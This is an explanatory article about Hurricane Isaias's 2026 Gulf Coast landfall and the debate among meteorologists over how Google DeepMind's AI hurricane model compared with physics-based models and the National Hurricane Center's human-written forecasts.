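# Meteorologists' reactions to Google DeepMind's forecast of Hurricane Isaias

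## Hurricane Isaias and the forecasts that disagreed about it

Hurricane Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle near Destin on the evening of October 9, 2026. It was the only hurricane of a very quiet Atlantic season and the first to hit the United States in two years. Meteorologists still discuss it mostly because of its forecasts. In the days before landfall, computer models differed on the storm's track, strength and timing. A neural network built by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, predicted landfall in the western Panhandle, while conventional models at first predicted Louisiana. Some forecasters took the result as proof that the best hurricane model in the world is now an AI system. Others, including the head of the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), were more guarded.

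An earlier, unrelated Hurricane Isaias, a Category 1 storm, crossed the Caribbean and the US East Coast in the summer of 2020. The two storms share a name because the World Meteorological Organization reuses each list of Atlantic storm names after six years.

### From depression to landfall

Forecasters describe a hurricane mainly by its track (the path of its center) and its intensity (its maximum sustained wind speed). The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by intensity alone, so it doesn't account for rain or storm surge, the rise in sea level as wind pushes water ashore. A major hurricane is one of Category 3 or higher, with winds of at least 111 mph.

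| Class | Sustained winds | When Isaias was at this strength |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical depression | up to 38 mph | October 6 |
| Tropical storm | 39–73 mph | from early on October 7 |
| Category 1 | 74–95 mph | from late on October 7 |
| Category 2 | 96–110 mph | at landfall, evening of October 9 |
| Category 3 | 111–129 mph | morning of October 9 |
| Category 4 | 130–156 mph | never |
| Category 5 | 157 mph or more | never |

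The National Hurricane Center (NHC) released its first official bulletin on the storm, *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026), at 4 p.m. Central time on Tuesday, October 6. The depression was off the Mexican coast, about 630 miles southwest of the mouth of the Mississippi River, with winds of 35 mph. The NHC expected it to become a hurricane by Thursday and to be somewhere near the northern Gulf Coast on Friday. No coastal watches or warnings were yet in effect.

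The depression became Tropical Storm Isaias early on Wednesday, when its winds reached 40 mph. By the 4 p.m. advisory they were at 65 mph, according to *Tropical Storm Isaias continues to strengthen, track shifting east* (Lucey, 2026), a report from a television station on the Mississippi coast. That night an Air Force Reserve crew dropped an instrument package into the storm's southwest side and measured hurricane-force wind in the lowest 150 meters of air. The NHC upgraded Isaias to a hurricane at 10:30 p.m. It was already October 8 in universal time, which meteorologists use, so Isaias tied the 1905 record for the latest first Atlantic hurricane of a season.

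Isaias strengthened despite wind shear, a change in the wind with height that tilts a storm and can pull it apart. On the morning of October 9, another Air Force crew found winds topping 120 mph about 200 miles south of the Panhandle. In *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast*, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) attributed the late surge in strength partly to a deep pool of very warm water under the storm's path. Then the shear increased, as forecasters had expected, and Isaias weakened over its last hours at sea. It came ashore at about 8:30 p.m. as a Category 2 hurricane with winds of 105 mph, according to NHC figures reported in Hindustan Times' *Where did Hurricane Isaias make landfall?* (2026). By the next morning it was a post-tropical storm over land.

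Hurricane Isaias killed at least four people, according to Reuters' *Insured losses from Hurricane Isaias could reach $2 billion, Verisk says* (2026), published four days after landfall. The Associated Press' *Hurricane Isaias kills at least 4, knocks out power to 900,000* (2026) had reported that falling trees killed two of them and that about 900,000 customers lost power. The data firm Verisk estimated insured losses at $1 billion to $2 billion. The catastrophe modelers Karen Clark & Co. estimated about $3 billion, according to William Rabb's *KCC Says Isaias Insured Losses to Be $3 Billion* (2026). Floridians filed about 55,000 claims, worth an estimated $651 million, within about two weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026), published in November. That total covers only early claims in one state, so it does not show that the two modeled estimates were too high.

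### The models and the official forecast

A physics-based model calculates future weather from equations for the atmosphere. The American GFS and the European IFS do this for the whole globe, and some other models do it in finer detail for hurricanes alone. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict how the atmosphere evolves. DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, is an AI weather model. It usually appears in NHC bulletins as GDMI, the label for the average of its ensemble.

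An ensemble is a set of forecasts, or members, for the same period, and the differences among them show how uncertain the outcome is. The meteorologist Matt Lanza (2026) gave an example in *Tropical Depression 9 likely to threaten the central or eastern Gulf Coast*, published on October 6 in his newsletter The Eyewall. Google runs a version of its model with 1,000 members. The storm became a major hurricane at some point in 55 percent of them, but was still one when it reached land in only 22 percent. A single forecast would have given one wind speed at the coast, while the ensemble showed that the storm would most likely be past its peak by then, with a risk of a stronger storm that Lanza thought too large to ignore.

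Forecasters also use consensus forecasts, which blend several models, sometimes after correcting the models' known biases. The relevant one for Isaias is the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), named after the government's Hurricane Forecast Improvement Program (HFIP).

Human specialists at the NHC write the official forecast, which is separate from all of these models. They compare the models, decide how far to trust each one, and publish a new forecast every six hours with a discussion of their reasons. Television stations, emergency managers and governors use that forecast.

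Meteorologists judge a forecast by verification, which means comparing it with what the storm did. The basic measure is track error, the distance between a storm's forecast position and its actual position at the same time. Track error usually grows with lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast is made, so a fair comparison uses forecasts with the same lead time. HurriLab, a weather technology company in North Carolina, published such comparisons within a week of landfall, and Lowry (2026) shared them with his readers in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*.

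### Louisiana or Florida

Isaias was going to travel east-northeast across the southern Gulf and then turn north, but nobody knew how far east it would get before the turn. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), from early on October 8, explains why the storm would turn. High pressure east of the Bahamas was building westward and strengthening the flow from the south over the eastern Gulf, while a trough, an elongated dip in the jet stream, was deepening over Texas. Together they would steer the storm north within a day or two. It would hit Louisiana or Mississippi if it turned early, and Alabama or Florida if it turned later.

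The physics-based models at first favored the western outcome, with a weaker and slower storm, while the AI models favored the eastern one, with a stronger storm that arrived sooner. The gap narrowed in later forecasts.

On October 6 the NHC's first landfall forecast had a Category 2 hurricane coming ashore somewhere between New Orleans and Panama City Beach, a range of some 250 miles, as Karissa Klos (2026) reported for the channel WeatherNation in *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf*. That evening Lanza narrowed the range to the stretch between Biloxi, Mississippi, and Destin. He described Google's run from that morning as pointing toward the "central Gulf Coast", a label that the NHC applied the same afternoon to everything from southeastern Louisiana to the Florida Panhandle. DeepMind's model gave about a 90 percent chance of a hurricane on that first day, but Lanza's account does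 not show it singling out Destin.

Atmostorm's *Tropical Storm Isaias* (2026), a tracking page that relays NHC data, showed the official track early on October 7 ending near Mobile, Alabama. At 10 a.m. Central time, the NHC moved its track east but left it west of both GDMI and HCCA, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026), which recounts the center's discussions. The NHC's specialists said they issued coastal watches with that advisory because forecasts on the eastern side showed a stronger and faster storm. By the end of the day, Joe Gallinaro (2026), in *Tropical Storm Isaias predicted to avoid Louisiana*, told radio listeners in the state that the storm did not appear to threaten them.

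That evening Lanza (2026) wrote in *Tropical Storm Isaias appears destined for somewhere near the Florida Panhandle* that the hurricane models put landfall between Biloxi and Destin, while Google's model put it between Mobile Bay and Panama City. The ranges are each about 140 miles long and overlap for more than half their length, and their midpoints are only some 50 miles apart. Destin, at the eastern end of the first range, is near the middle of the second. With two days to go, the disagreement had narrowed from Louisiana versus Florida to which part of a fairly short stretch of coast would be on the dangerous side of the storm.

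In the 4 a.m. discussion on October 8, NHC forecaster Philippe Papin noted that the physics-based models were still farther west than the AI models. He continued to lean on GDMI and HCCA for the track, calling them "our best performing track guidance this year". His forecast track ran due north and met the coast near Orange Beach, Alabama, close to the Florida border. He forecast a peak wind of 110 mph, just below major hurricane strength and near the top of the models' range, which was also close to the GDMI and HCCA forecasts.

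The NHC had its track near Mobile by early Wednesday, well east of Louisiana, and gave DeepMind's model extra weight while the outcome was still uncertain. This makes it hard to describe the episode as a contest between a machine and human forecasters. The NHC also considered a consensus forecast and did not move its track all the way to the eastern edge of the forecasts. On the morning of landfall, Lanza (2026), using a map from Google in *Isaias, now a major hurricane, will approach the western Florida Panhandle tonight*, expected the center to cross between Gulf Shores, Alabama, and Destin. The hurricane made landfall at the eastern end of that range. Determining the size of the errors and comparing them across models requires measurements at matching lead times.

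### What the difference meant for people on the coast

A shift of 50 or 100 miles in the track can decide whether a town floods. Winds around a northern-hemisphere hurricane blow counterclockwise, so on a south-facing coast they push the sea onto the land east of the center and tend to blow offshore west of it. A landfall at Biloxi would have put Mobile Bay east of the center, but the landfall near Destin put it to the west.

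The surge forecasts changed accordingly. On October 7 the NHC expected as much as 5 to 7 feet of water above ground near and east of the landfall point. By the morning of October 9 it had raised the forecast to 6 to 9 feet from the Florida–Alabama border to Grayton Beach, just east of Destin, and Lanza pointed out that the forecasts for Mobile Bay and the Alabama coast had dropped. Evacuation orders are mainly meant to protect people from water. Lowry reminded readers that morning that water has historically caused roughly 90 percent of hurricane deaths, and added that people often need to move only a short way inland to escape it.

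The worst wind is also usually to the right of a hurricane's track. But *Isaias* (Rabb, 2026) reports that the eastern side of the storm's eyewall, the ring of storms around the center, did not produce the strongest winds or the most wind claims. Okaloosa County, where Destin lies, and neighboring Walton County together had fewer claims than expected. Even a perfect forecast of the landfall point would not by itself have shown where wind damage would be worst.

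The models also disagreed about the storm's speed, which determined how long people had to leave. The hurricane made landfall a little over three days after the first advisory, which is short notice. On October 7, the NHC issued a hurricane watch from Bay St. Louis, Mississippi, to Indian Pass, Florida, meaning that hurricane conditions were possible there within 48 hours. When the NHC moved its forecast track east at 10 a.m. that day, landfall was about 58 hours away. If its specialists had trusted the slower models and waited for another day of data, residents would have lost a large share of that time, and probably some of the daylight for driving.

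In *Tropical Storm Isaias is forecast to strike the US Gulf Coast*, Rico and Collins (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Okaloosa County, Florida, ordered some coastal areas to evacuate on October 7, when Isaias was still a tropical storm. The governors of Florida and Alabama declared states of emergency, and at least four Florida school districts canceled classes. Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, was already warning that Isaias could make landfall as a major hurricane as soon as Friday evening. On October 8, officials ordered evacuations for most coastal zones in the western Panhandle.

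The NHC kept its warnings much wider than its forecast track. On the morning of October 8, its hurricane warning stretched from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the eastern edge of Bay County, Florida, and its storm surge warning ran from the mouth of the Mississippi to Steinhatchee, on Florida's Big Bend. Both covered the area where the AI models predicted landfall and much of the coast where the physics-based models still showed a possible landfall.

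## The view that this is the best hurricane model yet

Michael Lowry made the boldest claim for DeepMind's hurricane model after Isaias. In Jessica Meszaros's NPR report *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), he called it "by far and away, the best performing computer model that we've ever seen".

Lowry has worked in both hurricane forecasting and emergency management. According to Local 10, the Miami television station where he is the hurricane specialist, he was a lead scientist at the NHC and developed new kinds of watches and warnings there. He later directed disaster plans for the southeastern United States at the Federal Emergency Management Agency. He has also worked for Florida's emergency management division, which dealt with seven hurricane disaster declarations in 2004 and 2005. He has written about DeepMind's model since its first season, for Local 10 and in his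 newsletter, Eye on the Tropics.

### How Lowry reached his verdict

Lowry was more cautious at first. Google announced the model in June 2025 as an experiment that NHC forecasters would evaluate during the season, and Hurricane Erin was its first prominent test that August. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiles statistics on forecast errors, found that it had the best track and intensity forecasts of Erin at lead times of up to three days. Lowry reported the result in Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025), but noted that Erin was "only one storm" and advised against relying on the new method too soon. He explained that developers train these models to keep the average error small, so a model may smooth out a sudden jump in a storm's strength. It may also fail in weather unlike its training data.

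Hurricane Melissa tested the first of those worries two months later. Its winds rose from 70 to 140 mph in less than a day, and it struck Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane. Google DeepMind (2026) credits its model with helping the NHC predict both the rapid strengthening and the landfall. The American GFS repeatedly predicted that Melissa would turn out to sea, and its average five-day track error exceeded 500 miles, as Lowry wrote in a post that Gizmodo quoted.

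By June 2026 Lowry had lost most of his caution. In Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), he wrote that he could have expected a good AI model to compete on track, but that the success of DeepMind's model on intensity in 2025 was "downright incredible". Many meteorologists had argued that to predict intensity well, a model needs fine detail of a storm's inner core and of the exchange between air and ocean. DeepMind's model had none of that detail, yet it beat the official intensity forecast at most lead times that year. In September, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that the model was leading on track for a second season, though HCCA was ahead on intensity. A week after Isaias, Lowry told his regular readers that the model's lead was "old news".

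Lowry based his view on more than Isaias. Fourteen months earlier, he had himself objected that Erin was just one storm, and he dropped his reservations as results came in from other storms.

Hurricane models have improved for decades, so the leading model in any recent year was probably also the best "ever seen" at the time. Lowry's articles support the more interesting claim that this model is unusually far ahead of its competitors. In 2025 it predicted storm tracks better than HCCA, a blend of models, even though a blend usually does better than any of its members because errors in opposite directions cancel. It also beat the official forecast, which was written by forecasters who could look at every model first. But Lowry's charts compare models within the same season. To show that no earlier model had such a lead, he would need the same comparison for the leading models of past decades.

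### A decade of progress in a year

Lowry also told Meszaros that AI developers are making advances "over the course of a year that would have taken us 10 years". His reason is that the developers of a traditional model release a new version once a year at best, while AI developers can improve theirs within months or even weeks.

Google updated its hurricane tracker mid-season in September 2025, and Lowry thought the update improved the forecasts before Melissa. For 2026 the company raised the maximum size of its ensemble from 50 members to 1,000, and by September it was also running an experimental 64-member system called WeatherNext 3. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' own AI model badly underestimated the strength of storms. In August 2026 its developers added a correction that cut the intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 season, but so far it applies only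 to the single forecast, not the ensemble.

The low computing requirements of AI models probably help. Lowry wrote in June that a trained AI model can produce a forecast in minutes on an ordinary laptop, whereas a physics-based model takes hours on a supercomputer. Developers can therefore quickly test a new idea on several past seasons.

Google also equates its model's improvement with about a decade of progress in meteorology. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that the model gives forecasters an extra day of accuracy on average, meaning its three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. An extra day is a lot for a storm like Isaias. The hurricane came ashore about 76 hours after the first advisory, so 24 hours is nearly a third of that time.

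Google's figure doesn't independently support Lowry's, however, because it measures a single improvement, from the older models to this one, while Lowry was describing a rate of progress. A change of method can bring ten years' worth of improvement at once and much less the following year. Fast updates could sustain Lowry's rate, but only if each year's version beat the last by about as much as this model beat the older ones. HurriLab found all the current versions of DeepMind's model virtually tied on Isaias, which offers little sign of such gains, though one storm is too few to separate versions that differ only modestly.

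### A new model in first place

Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that DeepMind's model "came out of the gate in first place". New models usually need years of refinement, and he said forecasters were not used to seeing one become the best so quickly. TechSpot (2025) reported on his preliminary comparison of model accuracy across 13 named storms of the 2025 season, in which DeepMind's model did far better than the traditional ones.

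Forecasters expect a slow start for good reason, since a season brings only a limited number of storms and each exposes different faults. The work can take many years. Lowry credits specialized physics-based hurricane models with most of the progress in intensity forecasting over the past 15 years, and he still calls that progress slow.

Some of the usual years of refinement had taken place on past storms before the public saw the model's forecasts. Google's researchers had worked on AI weather forecasting for several years. According to Google's *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, trusted testers had the forecasts for about two months and told the developers what would help them in their work. The NHC had also run the model on the 2022 to 2024 seasons, with results similar to those for Erin.

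That doesn't weaken McNoldy's point much. Good results on past storms are easier to get, because developers can keep adjusting a model until it fits those storms. DeepMind's model finished first on the storms of 2025, which nobody could have adjusted it to fit in advance.

AI models in general have not debuted this well. Lowry says the European Centre's AI model was excellent at forecasting storm tracks in 2025 but showed no skill at all on intensity. He attributes the difference to the training data. The European model learned from a coarse reconstruction of past weather in which hurricanes tend to be too weak, while Google also trained its model on the recorded intensities of past storms. Lowry told NPR that many other AI weather models remain unproven. He and McNoldy were praising one model for doing something its competitors had not yet managed, and both were uneasy that they can't explain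 its correct forecasts.

### Other forecasters who praised it

Wallace Hogsett told Lowry that forecasters seem to be seeing "a big jump in skill" compared with the past few decades. He was talking about AI models in general, and he added that no weather model would be perfect in his lifetime. Hogsett was the NHC's top science officer and led its adoption of AI models before he founded HurriLab, a weather technology company, in June 2026. He therefore knows these models well, but he also now has a commercial interest in the field. His opinion was milder in November 2025, when he still worked for the government. He told WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Florida, that AI would clearly be "a component of the hurricane forecast process" from then on.

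Dan Brown, chief of the NHC's Operations Division, said that the AI models "performed quite well for track" during Isaias. He thinks they are good at quickly picking up shifts in complex steering patterns, which made this storm difficult to forecast. Brown named DeepMind's model among the best aids for both track and intensity, along with HCCA. His remarks appeared in an AFP article that the South African broadcaster eNCA published as *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

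The same article says that a full week before Isaias formed, DeepMind's model indicated it could become a tropical cyclone. If so, the model was useful well before the argument over Louisiana and Florida began. But it is hard to judge the value of one early success without knowing how often the model gives a week's notice of storms that never develop.

### How the story spread

Lowry wrote on October 16 that AI hurricane models had "finally hit the mainstream" and linked to stories by CNN and the New York Times. CNN's story was from October 8. The Times' was from October 9, and Isaias reached the coast that evening. Neither newsroom could have had a full verification of the forecasts, because the storm had not finished its track.

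Lowry's phrase makes the story sound a little newer than it was. In 2025, the Miami Herald reported the model's success with Erin but warned that the sample was small. That November, Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025) ranked it first among 11 models for the season. But no hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025. Isaias was the first to do so since the model came into use, which probably explains much of the attention in October.

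Meszaros's report followed on October 26. NPR member stations carried it, including WNYC in New York, WLRN in South Florida, WJCT in Jacksonville and KCBX in California, so a reader could come across the same article and interviews several times. AFP's article, which eNCA published on November 11, added new interviews with Brown and with Ferran Alet, who leads DeepMind's work on cyclones.

Meszaros simplified somewhat when she wrote that the model had the western Florida Panhandle "right out of the gate". HurriLab's figures mostly support her, since they put DeepMind's model closest to the actual landfall and within a few hours of its timing three days ahead. But by Matt Lanza's account, Google's run from the morning of October 6 was less specific, favoring the correct side of the Gulf without singling out the western Panhandle.

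### What a comparison of maps can show

Packie Young posted a side-by-side comparison of Isaias forecasts on X. Such comparisons are popular because readers can take them in at a glance, and they are good evidence for a narrow question. If two models start from data for the same hour, and a map shows both forecasts and the storm's actual path, anyone can see which forecast was closer on that run.

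Whether this looks like the best hurricane model yet depends heavily on which run is considered. On October 6, a map of Isaias could have shown one forecast heading for Louisiana and another well to the east. By the next evening, a map would have shown the forecasts nearly agreeing.

Even a very accurate model can produce some bad forecasts. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than any competitor, including the official forecast. But according to Lowry, the model's forecasts jumped around erratically at first. A critic could have mapped one of the worse runs accurately and still given the wrong impression of how the model did on Lowell.

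Anyone who wants to praise a model after the event has the same freedom. The NHC issued 13 regular forecasts for Isaias before landfall. Suppose a model ran on the same schedule and beat another model on only a quarter of its runs. If the runs were independent, the chance that it would be ahead on at least one of the 13 is 1 − 0.75¹³, or about 98 percent. Successive runs resemble each other, so the real chance is lower, but a person choosing afterward could usually still find a map that made the model look good. It therefore matters whether someone chose the map before landfall, when nobody could know which runs would turn out well.

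Maps and averages can also give different impressions of a model when both are accurate. For Erin, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error over the first three days, but it missed the timing of the storm's turn out to sea. HCCA had a larger average error but caught the turn better. Lowry illustrated the difference with Ryan Maue's plots of all the forecasts from each model. This can happen because an average includes a storm's quiet days as well as the few hours that determine who is in danger.

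Timing errors are also easy to miss on a map. The physics-based ensembles predicted landfall for Isaias at least a day later than it happened, and a line across the coast doesn't show that unless the hours are marked along it. To judge which of two models is better overall, forecasters calculate the errors on every run that both produced and average them separately for each lead time.

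## The view that it is one tool among several

Michael Brennan, the NHC's director, accepts that DeepMind's model had the best track forecast for Isaias, but he told Meszaros that "every storm has different forecast challenges." The center therefore uses a "blend of the best models", both AI and physics-based, and people decide what to tell the public. He said DeepMind's model still needs work, and that the NHC's blended forecast did better on the intensity of Isaias. He also sees AI as the latest of many improvements. Errors in intensity forecasts are about half what they were when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, which he credits to better models and better data from satellites and aircraft.

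### Why forecasters blend models

The NHC's John Cangialosi showed in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do* that the best model for five-day Atlantic track forecasts often changed from one season to the next between 2001 and 2025. He also rates global physics-based models as good for track but not intensity, regional hurricane models as good for intensity but not track, and AI models as good for both but not for analyzing the environment around a storm. A forecaster who wants to know whether wind shear is about to increase would still turn to a global physics-based model.

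Wallace Hogsett, then still at the NHC, gave another reason in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). AI and physics-based models work differently, so they make different kinds of errors. Suppose two models typically miss the landfall point by 50 and 100 miles east or west, and their misses are unrelated. An even average of the two typically misses by about 56 miles (half the square root of 50² + 100²), which is worse than the better model alone. With 80 percent of the weight on the better model, the typical miss falls to about 45 miles. A model far more accurate than the others should therefore get more weight, but a much worse model can still improve the blend.

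Blending works badly when the models predict completely different outcomes. *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (Berg and Brown, 2013) uses Tropical Storm Nadine of 2012 as an example. A forecaster can leave out some models and average the rest, but Berg and Brown warned that it is very difficult to work out which ones to leave out. Isaias posed a similar problem. The average of a landfall in Louisiana and one in the Florida Panhandle is around Alabama, where the official track ended early on October 7. When Philippe Papin relied on GDMI and HCCA the next morning, he was choosing between models as well as blending them.

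### The six-hour cycle

NHC specialists start a new forecast at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. universal time. Berg and Brown, who were both hurricane specialists at the center, gave this timetable:

| Hours and minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The specialist studies the latest observations to estimate the storm's position, strength and size |
| 0:45 | Satellite estimates of the storm's position arrive |
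| 1:00 | The specialist enters the storm's details and starts the models that need them |
| 1:10 | Model forecasts arrive; the specialist checks them and prepares the track, intensity and wind-size forecasts |
| 2:00 | The NHC holds a call with National Weather Service offices and the Defense Department to settle watches, warnings and other hazards |
| 3:00 | The NHC issues the advisory |
| 3:15 | The NHC joins a call with the Federal Emergency Management Agency |
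| 6:00 | The next cycle begins |

The center still had three hours to produce each advisory in 2025, according to *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The first advisory on Isaias came out at 4 p.m. Central time, so its cycle had begun at 1 p.m.

Even a storm's intensity at the start of a forecast is uncertain, because instruments sample only a tiny part of the storm and rarely measure its strongest wind. Berg and Brown put the uncertainty in the NHC's estimate of current intensity at about 10 percent, so a hurricane listed at 100 mph might have winds of 90 or 110 mph.

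The large physics-based models also finish too late. The noon run of the American GFS is ready at about 4 p.m. universal time, an hour after the National Hurricane Center (NHC) has issued its forecast. The center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* explains that software therefore takes the run from six hours earlier and shifts it to match the storm's observed position and strength. If that run had put the storm 20 miles too far west at noon, the software would move the track 20 miles east. GDMI is DeepMind's forecast after this adjustment.

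### How HCCA weights its models

The NHC's simple consensus forecasts give every available model the same weight. HCCA gives them unequal weights, which it learns from a set of past forecasts, and also tries to correct their biases. In simplified form, for models with forecasts f₁, f₂ and so on:

HCCA forecast = w₁(f₁ − b₁) + w₂(f₂ − b₂) + …

Here b is a model's usual error in one direction, and w is its weight. If a model has tended to put storms 20 miles too far west, the correction moves its forecast 20 miles east before blending. A model whose errors are large and erratic gets a small weight, because no fixed correction can remove them.

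The NHC introduced HCCA as an in-house product before the 2015 season, according to *An evaluation of the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach* (Simon and Penny, 2017). *A Description of the Real-Time HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach* (Simon, Penny and colleagues, 2018) reports that in that first season, HCCA gave its largest track weights to the European Centre's main model and the GFS ensemble average. The intensity weights were more varied.

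A method like this needs a history of forecasts from each model, which a new model lacks. Developers can create that history by running the new model on old storms. But if they update the model every few months, the weights may reflect the typical errors of a version that nobody uses anymore.

### How DeepMind's model entered the process

Ferran Alet and Tom Andersson of Google DeepMind visited the NHC's headquarters in Miami in March 2025, according to Google. The hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross (2026) wrote in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that the DeepMind model's results on past storms persuaded the center to consider its forecasts along with many others. That year's season was the first in which the NHC used AI models of this kind in its real-time work. Cangialosi and colleagues noted that forecasts from some of these models did not reliably arrive in time,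 and forecasters did not have DeepMind's for the first two Atlantic storms.

Lowry wrote in Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) that DeepMind's model gave NHC forecasters extra confidence in October 2025 to issue unusually aggressive forecasts of Hurricane Melissa days ahead. They still wrote the forecasts themselves, but they might have predicted a weaker storm without the model.

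*New Publication* (2026), released in April by CIRA, a research institute at Colorado State University, reported that the model had done so well that the institute and the National Hurricane Center (NHC) were rebuilding both the simple consensus forecasts and HCCA to include it. By June 1, GDMI was one of six models in the NHC's simple consensus for track, one of eight for intensity and one of seven for the size of the wind field, but the NHC did not yet list it among the 11 inputs to HCCA.

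If that was still true in October, HCCA's forecasts for Isaias were made without DeepMind's model, so Papin had better reason to trust the two when they agreed. But they were not fully independent, because Google's model starts from the European Centre's estimate of current weather, as Norcross told Kearney (2026) in *How AI could help save lives this hurricane season*. HCCA includes the European Centre's own model, so an error in that estimate could skew both forecasts in the same direction.

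### Continuity from one forecast to the next

Brennan told Meszaros that human forecasters provide "a lot of" continuity. A model's forecast can change drastically between updates, and the NHC's specialists try to turn those changes into guidance that people can act on. Lowry compares the specialists to an airline pilot who waits to see whether turbulence lasts before changing altitude.

According to Berg and Brown, the previous official forecast is a "strong constraint" on the next one. The NHC can lose credibility if it makes a big change and then has to reverse it, so specialists normally move the track in small steps. Their example was Hurricane Dennis in 2005, when the choice was again between Louisiana and the Florida Panhandle. On July 6 the official track pointed to the far western Panhandle. Six hours later the models shifted toward New Orleans, but the NHC moved its track only as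 far as Alabama. Within another 12 hours most of the models had shifted back east, and the official track was very close to the path Dennis took.

The specialists picked Dennis because caution worked in that case. If the models had been right about New Orleans, the same caution would have left the official track too far east for several forecasts. If the models correctly moved a predicted landfall by 90 miles and the NHC closed a third of the remaining gap with each forecast, the official track would be 60 miles off in the first new forecast and still 27 miles off 12 hours later. The NHC doesn't follow such a formula, but Lowry says it knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency. It may have done so on October 7, when it moved the track for Isaias east, but not as far as either GDMI or HCCA did.

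There is good evidence that the NHC's forecasts are steadier than those of the older models. Cangialosi and colleagues compared how much four- and five-day track forecasts changed from cycle to cycle in 2023–25. The official forecasts changed less than those from the American, European and British global models, HCCA, and the simple track consensus, which was about as accurate as the official forecasts. The comparison did not include DeepMind's model.

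### The test of Hurricane Lowell

James Franklin compared DeepMind's model with the official forecast for Hurricane Lowell. In the last three days before the storm's closest approach to Hawaii, the forecasts shifted well to the east, and Kauaʻi and Niʻihau faced a possible direct hit.

Franklin plotted where successive forecasts, starting five days ahead, had put the storm at the time of that closest approach. Forecasts came out every six hours, so each source had about 20. He joined each source's predicted positions in the order they were issued and drew the storm's actual track beside them. The line is fairly smooth if the forecasts shift gradually and a squiggle if they swing back and forth.

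On the charts, DeepMind's line wavered while the NHC's moved steadily east. Franklin wrote that the official forecast seemed to have "homed in" on the track faster and "with better timing consistency". He cared about speed because officials who have the right track earlier can issue warnings earlier. Lowry published the charts in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) but gave no figure for the steadiness of either forecast, so the finding depends on how the two lines look.

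The reply is that DeepMind's model still had the smaller track errors, for Lowell as well as for the season. Both results can be true. Imagine four successive forecasts of where a storm will be at noon on Friday:

| Forecast | Model's error | Official forecast's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 miles east | 60 miles west |
| 2 | 30 miles west | 50 miles west |
| 3 | 30 miles east | 40 miles west |
| 4 | 30 miles west | 30 miles west |
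| Average error | 30 miles | 45 miles |
| Change each time | 60 miles | 10 miles |

The model is more accurate on average, but a mayor who followed it would see the storm's predicted position for a given time shift by 60 miles every six hours. The shift between two forecasts for the same time equals the difference between their errors, because the storm's true position is the same for both. Forecasts are therefore steady when their errors are similar, even if those errors are large.

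The two measures also covered different forecasts. The error averages for Lowell included forecasts for many times through September 8, often when the storm was far from land. Franklin's lines showed forecasts for the moment that mattered most to Kauaʻi and Niʻihau.

Lowell is fair evidence for Brennan's claim. Franklin once worked for the NHC, but he also published the averages that favored DeepMind's model, so he doesn't seem to have been protecting his old employer. However, the NHC's specialists could see the model's forecasts before writing their own, so the comparison shows what they added to the available models, not how they would have done without DeepMind's. It also doesn't show that only a person could have added it. A program that averaged the model's last three forecasts would remove some of the jumps too, so a stricter test would compare the NHC's forecasts with those averages.

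Forecasts for two other storms also suggest that the model is not jumpy in general. Norcross told Kearney that during Melissa, the other models' intensity forecasts fluctuated while Google's kept showing a Category 5 hurricane. In September 2025, when most models had Hurricane Imelda hitting the Carolinas, Google's consistently showed it turning sharply out to sea, which is what happened.

As models improve, it may matter less that human forecasters keep successive forecasts consistent. Two forecasts of a storm's position at the same moment can't be further apart than the sum of their errors. If each is within 20 miles of the true position, they can differ by at most 40 miles.

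### From a track to a warning

Brennan also credits human forecasters with translating a hurricane forecast into "the hazard space", meaning the surge, wind and rain that people will face. Cangialosi made the same point in his talk when he showed a DeepMind map of Melissa under the heading "AI Has All the Answers" and asked the audience whether the map gave them enough information to make decisions.

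To decide which counties need a hurricane warning, forecasters need to know the storm's track, how far its strong winds extend, and how wrong the track could be. The NHC sizes each circle in its forecast cone so that, based on the previous five years of errors, the storm's center should stay within it about two-thirds of the time. For a forecast 60 hours ahead in the Atlantic, the 2026 circle has a radius of 77 nautical miles, or about 89 miles. The watch for Isaias came out 58 hours before landfall. With errors of the usual size, there was about a one-in-three chance that the center would be more than 89 miles from its forecast position at landfall.

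The NHC issues watches about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds, and warnings about 36 hours before, because those winds make it dangerous to prepare outside. The winds can reach the coast many hours before the storm's center, so people who knew only the forecast landfall time would have less time to prepare than they thought.

DeepMind's model already predicts the size of the wind field, and the NHC blends that forecast with others. Hogsett expects AI models to soon produce thousands of possible outcomes, which would give better estimates of the risk from each hazard. But the NHC and local weather offices still have to agree where a warning should begin and end, and emergency managers have to be able to ask what the warning means for their county.

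### Whether AI will replace forecasters

Lowry, the model's strongest supporter, doesn't expect it to take forecasters' jobs. He told Meszaros that he feels no "existential crisis" about AI and called it "a boon for our business". In September he had written that model output is raw material that forecasters have to interpret and put in a form that helps the people at risk.

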